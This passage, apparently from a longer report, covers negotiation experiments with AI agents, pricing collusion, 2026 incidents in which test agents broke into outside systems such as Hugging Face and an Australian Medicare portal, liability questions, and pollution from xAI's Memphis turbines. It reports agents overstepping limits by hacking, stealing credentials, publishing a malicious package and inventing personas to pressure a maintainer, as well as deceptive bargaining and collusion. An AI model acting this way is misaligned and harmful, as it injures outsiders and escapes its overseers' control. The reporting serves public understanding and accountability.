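Zhu, Sun and colleagues had earlier found similar gaps in a simulation with nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba (*The Automated but Risky Game*, 2025). They collected prices for 100 real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which another AI model had estimated. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. Every model bargained with every other model as both buyer and seller, using a sample of 50 products.

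To measure what a weaker agent costs its client, Zhu and colleagues first had two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, negotiate with each other as a baseline. They then replaced one copy with a weaker model and compared the results in the 39 cases where every pairing had reached a deal.

| Weaker model | Extra paid when it was the buyer | Shortfall when it was the seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% | 14.1% |
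| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.1% | 6.9% |

The shortfall for weak sellers averaged about 9.5%. Zhu and colleagues describe this as lost profit, but their figures compare the prices buyers paid. The loss of profit would be larger, because a seller's costs do not fall with the price. Suppose a shop pays $800 for a computer and sells it for $905 instead of $1,000. Its revenue falls by 9.5%, but its profit falls by 47.5%, from $200 to $105.

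Households usually deal with companies as buyers, so the smaller loss, 2%, is closer to what they would face. On a $30,000 car, that is $600. A craftsman or small farmer who sold to a large company through a weak agent would face the larger loss. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so both percentages depend heavily on the expensive products and may be different for groceries.

Zhu and colleagues also compared six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model. The larger ones generally got better deals as both buyers and sellers. These results support the link between a model's capability and the deals it gets, but the models are now old, the prompts were simple, and the simulation had no real clients who could step in when a negotiation was going badly.

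### Deals that are worse than no deal

A client's disagreement point is what they have if talks fail. It protects them only if their agent rejects any deal that is worse, and some agents in these experiments accepted such deals.

In tests by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its client's budget about 12% of the time as a buyer and accepted a price below cost about 8% of the time as a seller. The corresponding rates for DeepSeek-R1 were 1.7% and 0.5%. Budget violations happened only when the budget was below the retail price, partly because a buyer with plenty of money has little reason to exceed the limit. The clients with the least to spend were therefore the most exposed to this error.

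Some agents bargaining for clients with larger budgets revealed the budget when the seller asked, and then agreed to pay more than the listed price. Agents with large budgets also tended to accept any offer they could afford. On average, they won discounts nearly 9 percentage points smaller than those won by agents with the smallest budgets.

Liang and Xu tested a more complicated negotiation, between a supplier and a shop. The shop knows whether demand for a product is likely to be high or low, but the supplier does not. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and both get nothing if they fail. Each unit costs 30 to make and sells for 60, so a shop that orders 40 units can take in at most 2,400 and should refuse to pay 2,500 for them.

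The study used nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in 9,840 negotiations. In 19.2% of negotiations between two copies of a company's least capable model, one side accepted a contract on which it expected to lose money, despite instructions in its prompt to refuse such offers. The rate was 0.6% for the companies' middle models and zero for their most capable ones.

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B made most of these errors, at rates of 36% and 20%, compared with 3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Gemini-2.5-Flash can reason through a problem before answering, and the other two cannot. Those two were also the oldest models in the study, so Liang and Xu do not claim to have separated the effect of reasoning from that of model age.

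These weak models were bargaining with copies of themselves, so a client can lose money without facing a stronger opponent. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check that a contract is profitable before the agent accepts it. A large company could easily add this check, but a household might not know that it needed one and may find it harder to value what it is buying.

### When the more capable model does not get more

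Liang and Xu's results also complicate the idea that the stronger agent takes the larger share, although it did when both models came from the same company. The table shows the buyer's share of the combined profit when two OpenAI models bargained, of which GPT-5.2 was the more capable.

| | GPT-5-mini buys | GPT-5.2 buys |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-mini sells** | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| **GPT-5.2 sells** | 35.2% | 37.9% |

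Clients got more with GPT-5.2, whichever model was on the other side. The split of profit also depended on which company made the model. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers got an average of 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. When the three companies' best models faced one another, Google's kept 48% of the profit as a seller and Alibaba's kept 27%.

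Liang and Xu conclude that a model's provider predicts the split more reliably than its capability rank does. The negotiations between different companies' models only partly support this. They paired top models with one another, so they show that models of similar rank can bargain very differently. To show that provider can outweigh capability, the study would also have had to match one company's weaker models against another's stronger ones.

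Patience had the largest measured effect. Each agent's prompt included both sides' discount factors, which measure patience in Thompson's model of taxation. A low factor gave an agent a strong reason to settle quickly. Buyers received 71% of the profit when only they were patient and 40% when only the seller was.

The experiment explained only about 15% of the variation in the split. Patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation, or about 14% of the total, while capability rank accounted for 8% of the explained variation. This calculation did not include the provider.

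A client can choose how patient its agent acts, so a supplier who needs money by Friday could tell its agent to negotiate as though it could wait for months. This might be an easy defence for a client in a weak position. But in the experiment each agent knew how patient the other was. A real buyer would have no reason to believe a supplier's claim that it could wait, and the supplier would still be without the money it needs if the talks went on past Friday.

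### Leverage that agents fail to use

Agents responded to patience, but less than theory predicts. When the buyer was impatient and the seller patient, the standard theory predicts that the buyer would get about 13% of the profit, but the buyer got 40%. When the positions were reversed, the predicted share was 91% and the buyer got 71%. The weaker, less patient side therefore did considerably better than it would have against a perfectly calculating opponent.

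In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that AI agents responded even less to leverage. The agents negotiated over a house that the buyer valued at $235,000 and the seller at $225,000. In earlier experiments with the same house, people had typically settled at the midpoint, $230,000. Shah and colleagues then varied how much time pressure each side faced and how good its alternative to a deal was.

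A seller with a good alternative and plenty of time should get a higher price than one with neither. When the agents had full information about the house, three of the four models each reached the same median price for the strong seller as for the weak one. The median was $235,000 for one of these models and $225,000 for another. With the fourth model, the weak seller got more than the strong one.

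Shah and colleagues conclude that negotiating ability does not improve with better models, but they tested only small OpenAI models, so the conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Because each model bargained with a copy of itself, the experiment also does not show whether a more capable agent would notice that the other side was desperate and take advantage of it.

Even large models may notice an advantage and fail to use it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, such as price, colour and warranty. In some negotiations, the seller's agent received a ranked list of the buyer's priorities. A skilled seller would give way on the buyer's top priorities and ask for a higher price in return.

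The agents' written reasoning showed that they understood the list, but they often made concessions without asking for anything in return. On a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is an ideal deal, informing the seller raised the buyer's average result from 0.65 to 0.72. The seller's own result fell from 0.45 to 0.40, though a drop that small could be due to chance. The final price depended much more on the first price either side mentioned than on how much each side cared about price. When the agents were required to plan an exchange before every offer, their deals were no more efficient and more negotiations failed.

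*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) found a similar pattern with five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The agents haggled over cheap groceries. When only the seller knew both the lowest price it could accept and the highest price the buyer could pay, the buyer still took between 58% and 70% of the gain from trade. When only the buyer knew both limits, the seller took between 62% and 68%. The side that knew less opened with ambitious offers, and the other side conceded.

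These findings are mildly reassuring for people with little leverage, because an agent that does not exploit its advantages will leave them better terms. They also suggest that current agents only partly resemble the calculating AI in the formal models. But Cosentino and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models did exploit private information when they bargained over price alone. A company also has a reason to correct an agent that gives away its profits.

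### Training agents to bargain harder

Miceli-Barone and colleagues tried making such a correction by training Qwen3-8B, a small model, with a reward based on the share of the gain it won. They trained only the buyer in one version and only the seller in another.

Suppose a seller could get $1 for a bag of rice elsewhere, and the buyer could buy the same rice elsewhere for $2. The gain from trade is $1, and an even split gives a price of $1.50. Training the buyer lowered the average price by about 45% of the gain, or 45 cents in this example. Training the seller raised it by 35% or 47% of the gain, depending on the training method.

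With the more effective method, the trained seller's average price was higher than the buyer's limit. In the example, the untrained buyer would be paying more than $2 for rice that it could still get elsewhere for $2. A good alternative offers little protection to a client whose agent accepts deals like this.

Training also made the agents less honest. Another AI model read the negotiations and scored each agent from 0 for outright lies to 4 for being helpful even against its own interest. A score of 2 meant that the agent withheld information without lying. Before training, agents that knew more than the other side already scored close to 1, which meant that they misled it without quite lying. In one negotiation, a seller that could have accepted $1.29 for its rice asked for $1.95 and called it a fair price. Training lowered the score by 0.35 for buyers and by up to 0.72 for sellers.

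The researchers rewarded only better deals, not deception. One trained model's messages stayed bland and polite while its offers went beyond what the other side could accept, so a client who checked only the tone of a conversation might miss the harm.

When the researchers trained one model to play both roles against itself, it favoured sellers and closed fewer deals. In some conditions, this reduced the two sides' combined gain by up to 14% of the gain available. If every company trained its agents to bargain harder, some companies could end up worse off along with their customers.

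The experiment is a reason for concern, but it doesn't measure what commercial agents do. It involved training only one small model, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and the honesty scores depend on another model's judgement. The agents also never met the same opponent again, so they had no reputation to protect. Still, both training methods produced the same pattern. Companies that negotiate thousands of contracts have far more reason to pay for such training than a household that buys a car once in ten years.

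### People outside the deal

In these studies, an agent bargained for every party. Experiments on collusion come closer to testing harm to outsiders, because sellers who agree to keep prices high leave their customers out of the agreement.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), AI agents bought and sold in a simulated market. Sellers colluded more when they could message one another, and GPT-4.1 colluded more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Regulatory oversight could reduce collusion, but urgency could sustain it. Sellers who colluded more tended to make less profit overall, so the inflated prices buyers faced did not benefit the sellers either.

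*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which pricing agents reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and small changes in their prompts had large effects. A shopkeeper who asked an agent only to maximise profit could therefore end up overcharging customers in a way that would be illegal if shopkeepers had arranged it among themselves.

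It is uncertain how often such collusion would happen in a real market. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), agents that valued future profits kept prices high, while short-sighted ones competed. The measured excess fell from 36% with three patient sellers to 11% with four and 3% with five. Collusion also weakened when sellers differed in patience or access to data. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), however, finds that mixing different language models does not reliably prevent collusion. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) also reports collusion, along with sabotage, in experiments with groups of Claude agents.

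Customers who face a cartel are still better placed than many outsiders, because they can buy less or look for another seller. Someone who lives downwind of a factory has neither option when the factory's agent and a customer's agent agree to increase production. A limited search for experiments from 2025 and 2026 found no good test of a deal between agents that harms someone outside it. The bargaining studies cover only people represented by unequal agents, so they can't be used to measure the effects on people who have no agent.

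*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that orders supplies for a company. The order can reduce a rival's sales and, if the product affects safety, put workers at risk, although neither the rival nor the workers authorised the agent to act. Someone else's gain may offset the rival's loss, as Pigou argued about cheaper machines, but no such gain offsets an injury to a worker. An agent can also place forty orders before anyone checks the first. Courts can make someone pay for the harm only if they can trace it to a particular decision, so the book recommends keeping records that link each action to the decision behind it.

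Researchers could test whether AI agents agree to contracts that harm outsiders by making small changes to the existing experiments. Suppose a contract would earn a factory and its customer 30 between them but cost a nearby town 50. A cleaner version would earn them 25 and cost the town nothing. Liang and Xu's measure of efficiency includes only the two sides' profits, so the first contract would score higher. An experiment could record how often agents chose the cleaner version, and whether that changed when their prompts mentioned the town, when the cleaner version cost their clients more, or when the town had an agent that could object.

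## Incidents in which AI agents harmed outsiders

Between April and July 2026, AI agents attacked outsiders' computer systems during tests run by AI companies or a government body. The victims included a technology company, a government agency and the maintainer of a free software project. None had agreed to take part, so the harm to them was a negative externality.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

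Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder accessed a limited set of internal data and several credentials (keys and passwords for the company's services). OpenAI later reported that the agents had also downloaded four private collections of Hugging Face's code. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, replace the credentials and bring in outside investigators, and its staff worked around the clock. It found no evidence of tampering with its public models and data.

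It advised its users to replace their access keys and check recent activity on their accounts, so some of the burden fell on them. If 100,000 users had each spent ten minutes on this, they would have lost nearly 17,000 hours in total, but each user's loss would have been too small to be worth suing over.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. OpenAI had reduced such safeguards for the agents it was testing, so the safeguards restricted Hugging Face more than the intruder. Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers.

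On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day.

OpenAI had chances to prevent the harm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs the company missed or failed to act on. In late May, an internal team saw agents getting internet access they were not supposed to have. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the same hacking test, but the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI took some precautions after an outage in early July and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in.

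The agents gained nothing from the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them already had the answers but acted because they mistakenly believed that the scoring system would also check how they had found them. But OpenAI did benefit from looser controls, because stricter ones slow research. When it tightened them in July, it said it was doing so "at the cost of research velocity" (OpenAI, 2026). Until then, Hugging Face had unknowingly borne part of the risk of that faster research.

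The agents also used four accounts, each on a different online service, and used two of those accounts only to read data. OpenAI said it was notifying the companies that run the services, so the account holders may have had to rely on those companies to tell them.

### Three organisations in Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents happened in April. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the tests.

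During a test, Claude took credentials from one organisation and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of real data. The organisation's only connection with the test was that its web address matched the name of a fictional company.

In another incident, Claude published a harmful software package on PyPI, a public library of code. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. Anthropic notified the company and PyPI, but does not say whether it traced the owners of the other 14 systems. In the last incident, a model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded the target was real.

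Anthropic identified all three incidents on 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July, though it was still trying to reach one of them when it published its account on 30 July. The other two had not noticed anything, and Anthropic began working with them on repairs. It did not name any of the three, which may protect them from embarrassment and further attacks but also prevents anyone else from checking what they lost or whether the help was enough.

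### The maintainer of a free software project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents had targeted individual people during one of its tests in late July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. The agent invented several people and posed as them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused.

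The agent also sent other people messages and files, some of which contained malicious code. One member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it in a secure environment built for the purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the other two. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by a single agent rather than separate incidents.

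AISI says it has found no evidence of real-world harm. That may be right if harm means damaged systems or stolen data, but the maintainer still had to spend time examining the code and dealing with people who did not exist. Open-source maintainers are often unpaid. If such approaches became common, maintainers would lose more time, and a tired or busy one might approve something dangerous.

AISI worked with GitHub, the website the agent had used, to notify the users it had contacted and remove what it had left behind.

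### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test, and nobody had asked it to hack anything. When the site denied it some information, the agent got around the restriction, read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

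The non-public material included aggregate statistics and internal file names. The Australian government said the agent did not appear to have accessed any personal information. The known harm to Australia has therefore been mainly the work of investigating, plus any loss of public trust in the government.

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach happened. OpenAI emailed a public mailbox that researchers normally use to report security flaws. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company said it had spent the time since August "validating and investigating the facts".

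Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had not detected the agent. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says that emails and texts show delays in the Australian government too.

### Whether the agents singled out weak victims

The agents went to Hugging Face because it might hold the answers to a test, and to the Medicare site because it held statistics. They did not choose victims for their lack of bargaining power. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report on the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The incidents are examples of harm without hostility, which the formal models also predict.

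Weak security made some victims easier to harm. Anthropic says its models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Organisations that cannot afford good security may therefore suffer more often, even if no agent seeks out victims who cannot fight back.

It is hard to tell how far the agents understood what they were doing. In all four runs that affected one organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real but continued the attack. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". According to a passage from AISI's technical paper quoted by Willison, a software developer, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

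The incidents are also weak evidence of how often agents harm outsiders in ordinary use. Agents took unauthorised actions in 8% of AISI's runs, whereas Anthropic found break-ins in about one run in 23,500. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, its instructions wrongly implied that the task was impossible without breaking the rules. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

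Most of these details come from the organisations responsible for the agents, which have an interest in how the incidents look. Hugging Face is an exception, because it published its account before OpenAI knew of its own involvement. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, provide another partial check. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI could redact their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise.

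### What the victims obtained

| Victim | Time from harm to notice | Time from discovery to notice | Known redress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 7 to 9 days | Same day | Public admission, help with its investigation, access to OpenAI's models for defence |
| Three organisations in Anthropic's tests | About three to four months for the earliest | 3 days | Help with repairs for the two that Anthropic reached |
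| Software maintainer | Not stated | Not stated | Notification, removal of the agent's material |
| Australian government | 84 days | 30 days | Public admission, technical information |

A government has far more leverage over OpenAI than a small company has, but Australia still waited longer to be told after the breach was discovered than the organisations in Anthropic's tests did. It could not use its leverage until it knew about the breach. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and had already announced it, so OpenAI could not have kept the break-in secret, though it could perhaps have hidden its own part for a while.

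Australia could use its leverage once it knew what had happened. Albanese complained directly to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the government set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed a crime. OpenAI said publicly that its models "took actions we did not intend". A software maintainer could not have started a criminal inquiry or expected to speak with Altman.

Hugging Face was well known enough to make public demands. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish complete records of the agents' actions and to provide $100 million of computing power for Hugging Face's users to build defences. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported in late July that OpenAI had agreed to neither and that Delangue had not sued. He had reported the attack to the police before he knew who was responsible, but The Record's *OpenAI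 models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes him as saying he strongly believes that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

On 2 September, US Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained in a letter to Altman that OpenAI had still not released the logs Casar had requested in August. By early October 2026, no payment to any of these victims or court ruling on the incidents appears to have become public.

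### Who is liable when many copies act

A victim who wants compensation has to identify someone to sue. This is simplest when one organisation made the agents, ran them and designed the test conditions, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face case. The maintainer would have a harder choice, because Anthropic made the model that invented the false identities, but AISI ran it, gave it internet access and had its filters switched off, so each could blame the other. In Anthropic's own tests, neither the company nor Irregular noticed that the models could reach the internet. Anthropic said it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is not the same as accepting legal liability.

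Many copies of an agent can also divide an attack among themselves. In a summary of the METR and Redwood findings, Greenblatt wrote that about 1,200 agents were involved. One of OpenAI's agents posted Hugging Face credentials where other agents could read them, and others used what they found there. In AISI's test, later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The run that did the visible damage may therefore contain only the last step of the attack.

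OpenAI ran all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a court could determine who should pay without deciding which copy was responsible. Assigning liability would be harder if the agents worked for different companies. Suppose one company's agent finds a password and shares it, another's uses it to break in, and a third's copies the data, causing a loss of 90. If a court divides the liability equally and one of the companies is bankrupt, the victim recovers 60. If each company is liable for the whole loss, the victim can collect 90 from any company that can pay, and the companies can settle the shares among themselves. A company whose agent played a minor part could reasonably call this unfair, but if liability is divided, the victim, who played no part in the attack, bears the share of any company that can't pay.

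The victim may also have to prove fault, which in an ordinary negligence claim means showing that the company failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. OpenAI's missed warnings would help such a claim. Each disclosed incident also makes it harder for the next company to argue that it could not have foreseen one. A criminal case is usually more difficult, because laws against hacking generally require someone to have intended or known about the intrusion, and no person appears to have told the agent to enter the Medicare system. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports that some specialists still favour prosecution. Australia's taskforce will also consider whether existing law is adequate for AI.

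People disagree about who was at fault in the Hugging Face case. Delangue called it the first cyberattack by an autonomous agent, while some security researchers blamed OpenAI for failing to isolate its test properly. The Next Web argues that the answer determines what OpenAI owes, since a company that made one mistake might owe an apology rather than a fund. But Hugging Face had to rebuild the same machines either way, and OpenAI was in a much better position than Hugging Face to prevent the attack.

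### Proposals for making someone pay

One solution is strict liability, under which whoever runs an agent pays for the harm it does, even if they were careful. Courts already apply this rule to some dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. A victim would not have to prove what the company's staff knew, and the company would bear the cost of its own risks.

Compensation deters harm only if victims find out who harmed them. Suppose better isolation would cost a company 5 and remove a one-in-ten chance of causing harm worth 100. The expected harm is 10, so the isolation is worth buying. But if only a third of victims ever learn who was responsible, the company can expect to pay only about 3.3 in compensation, and it saves money by leaving the isolation out. Tripling the compensation would restore the incentive, but victims who never found out would still get nothing. A legal duty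 to notify victims quickly would help with both deterrence and compensation. The two organisations that Anthropic reached didn't know anything had happened to them, so without notice they could not have made a claim.

*How to Count AIs* proposes a new kind of corporation for AI agents. If a group of agents operated through one, a victim could sue the corporation without working out which copy of an agent did what. The victim could collect only what the corporation owned, however, so the law might also have to require insurance or a minimum reserve. Salib and Goldstein suggest giving AI systems themselves property and legal duties, but victims could then collect only what those systems owned.

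Members of Congress responded to the Hugging Face attack with a bill that would require a "kill switch" for AI. A switch might limit the damage from a future attack, but it would not compensate anyone for damage already done. Somebody would also have to notice the attack in time to use the switch, and OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until a week after it ended.

Better records would make every kind of claim easier to prove, but the company that ran the agents usually controls what records exist. METR has called for independent investigations of serious incidents. The Decoder reports that investigators would establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether training had encouraged the behaviour. They would need deep access, and a full investigation could take weeks or months, though in a narrower one they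 could publish basic facts sooner. Some critics want the law to require this access, as it does for investigators of aircraft accidents, because a company that admits investigators voluntarily can also set the terms. A public investigation would be most useful to victims like the software maintainer, who could not pay for one and cannot make a company open its files.

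## Costs observed today among residents, electricity customers and workers

Most of the costs that people bear from AI today come from things its owners want, such as running a data centre or employing fewer people. In these cases, AI is its owners' instrument, not an agent with goals of its own. The break-in at Hugging Face was different, because OpenAI did not want its agents to do it.

### Gas turbines near Memphis

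xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and now belongs to SpaceX, has two large data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Connecting a large data centre to the electricity grid can take years, so the company brought in gas turbines to generate its own power.

Colossus 1 had as many as 35 turbines. The NAACP, a national civil rights organisation, said the turbines had no permits, while county officials said none were needed. According to Floodlight's *A different set of rules*, environmental lawyers published thermal images in April 2025 showing more than 30 of the turbines running. In July, after local protests, the county issued a permit for 15. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports that the company removed the other 20.

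Researchers at the University of Tennessee studied satellite data on the surrounding air for TIME. Average levels of nitrogen dioxide, which irritates the lungs and contributes to smog, were 3% higher after June 2024 than before, and peak levels right next to the site were 79% higher. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the turbines' effect from that of weather or traffic, and the small change in the average suggests that any effect was brief or very local.

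The evidence is much stronger for Colossus 2. Its turbines stand about a mile from the data centre, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The first arrived in August 2025, and a year later there were 69. Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company it did not need an air permit because the turbines were on trailers and therefore "mobile" and "temporary".

*Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared satellite readings from 2026 with readings from the same days and hours in the two previous years. From April to July, nitrogen dioxide around the turbines was about 50% higher than in the earlier years. This was the most unusual increase at any of 656 urban locations since 2020. The increase grew as the company added turbines, and it extended downwind. Two nearby power plants would have needed combined emissions about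 75 times higher to cause it.

About 116,000 people live in the area with the largest increase. Of them, two-thirds live in Tennessee, 76% are Black and 27% live below the poverty line, compared with 18% in the Tennessee county that includes Memphis and 10% in the Mississippi county where the turbines stand. The area has no official nitrogen dioxide monitor, and the nearest one with recent data is 25 kilometres away, so, as with leaded petrol, residents had no easy way of knowing what they were breathing.

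Memphis had a pollution problem before the turbines arrived. *Relationship of Racial Composition and Cancer Risks from Air Toxics Exposure* (2014) estimated that toxic air pollutants would cause cancer in 55 of every million residents over their lifetimes, a higher risk than in at least 95% of the country. ProPublica describes Boxtown, a Black neighbourhood in the south-west of the city that activists say nearby industry has polluted for decades. The turbines' added pollution may harm people who are already ill more than it would harm healthy people.

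### How many people the turbines harm

Qiang and colleagues estimate that gases from the turbines cause about 4.4 premature deaths a year, which they value at $49 million. They calculated emissions from the number and type of turbines, then modelled how the gases spread and turn into fine particles. Using a more recent study of how particles affect death rates nearly doubles the estimate to 8.5. Neither estimate includes asthma, the effects of ozone, or the particles that the turbines emit directly.

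The particles take hours to form, so about half of these deaths would occur more than 150 kilometres from the turbines, and over 80% outside Mississippi. Nobody will be able to tell which four people in a given year died because of the turbines. These victims cannot sue, and they could not have bargained with xAI beforehand.

The size of the emissions is also uncertain. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, used satellite images to estimate them directly at an average of 870 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour after February 2026, while Qiang and colleagues calculated 216 for April to July. If deaths rise in proportion to emissions, the higher figure implies nearly 18 deaths a year. But Gauld and colleagues had to multiply their raw estimate by 1.78, a correction based on seven other power plants. One reason to prefer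 the lower figure is that it is consistent with the amount of gas that pipelines later delivered to the site. Both papers are preprints, and both find that the turbines emit more than the permanent power plant planned for the site will be allowed to, about five times as much in one paper and 19 times in the other.

Most of this pollution could have been avoided with selective catalytic reduction, which uses ammonia to break down nitrogen oxides in the exhaust. Fourteen of the turbines already had it. The turbines without it produced about 98% of the fleet's nitrogen oxides, and Qiang and colleagues estimate that installing it on those turbines would prevent 88% of the deaths.

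They also calculated that, on a new turbine that runs for 30 years, the device prevents harm worth about 1.5 times its cost. But if a regulator considers only a single year at one site, the device prevents harm worth less than a fifth of its cost. If Mississippi counted only harm to its own residents, the benefit would be less than a third of the cost even over 30 years. A regulator could therefore carefully protect Mississippi's interests and still leave the device off, because most of the people who would benefit live elsewhere.

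The turbines' pollution may do no more damage overall than pollution from grid power. Their nitrogen oxides do about 3.6 times as much damage per unit of electricity as the grid's, but coal plants on the grid emit more of other pollutants. When Qiang and colleagues counted those too, the total damage was about equal. Even so, people in south Memphis would not have been exposed to the extra nitrogen dioxide if the power had come from distant plants.

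### What the residents have obtained

The NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which allows private citizens to sue polluters. The NAACP asked the court to stop the turbines until they have permits and to impose penalties of up to $124,400 a day, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026).

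In June the US Justice Department entered the case on the company's side. It argued that the data centre was important to national security and that the federal government alone could end such lawsuits. Judge Debra Brown let the department join but refused to dismiss the case. Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) quotes her as writing that Congress intended individuals to be able to sue even when governments "decline to enforce the Clean Air Act".

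On 30 October she also rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case. xAI had argued that its turbines were exempt because they are mobile, that the plaintiffs had no right to sue, and that such lawsuits are unconstitutional. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* reports that she disagreed on all three points. Mississippi's regulator replied that it was not a party to the case and that the order did not bind it. Setty's (2026) *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* reports that on 30 November the federal government asked for permission to appeal.

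These rulings let the case continue but do not decide whether the company broke the law. After the October ruling, the NAACP's lawyers said the court had yet to rule on their request for an immediate halt. Meanwhile, the regulator has allowed some turbines to stay longer because the permanent plant is late. Most of the turbines without the pollution control must now be removed between March and July 2027, almost two years after the first turbines arrived.

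xAI says it will replace the turbines with a larger plant that has a permit. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports that this could take at least a year. Mississippi approved 41 permanent turbines with pollution controls in March 2026, and the NAACP's lawyers have appealed against that permit as well, arguing that it relies on faulty data.

The state has been stricter about water. La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* describes notices of violation for building on about 30 acres without permits that protect streams from dirty runoff. The company says it is cooperating and has told investors that it may have to pay the state up to $6.1 million.

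Penalties in the NAACP's case would also go mainly to the government, so a victory could reduce the pollution without compensating the people who had breathed it. Some Mississippi residents have brought a separate case for nuisance, negligence and emotional distress, which could win them compensation. xAI has asked the court to dismiss it. MLex's *Mississippi residents' defends US claims over xAI data center plant* (2026) reports the residents' objection that the company wants to discuss jobs, the benefits of AI and national security, when the case concerns people's right "to live peacefully in their residences".

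xAI gained the most from the turbines, because it could start using Colossus 2 well before the permanent plant was ready. The firm that leases them to it has a seven-year contract to supply the power. Southaven stands to gain some jobs and taxes from an investment that xAI puts at $20 billion. The city of Memphis decided in 2025 to spend a quarter of the property tax it collects from xAI in neighbourhoods near the company's site. That gives some residents a share of the gains, though it does not reduce the pollution.

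### Who pays to connect a data centre

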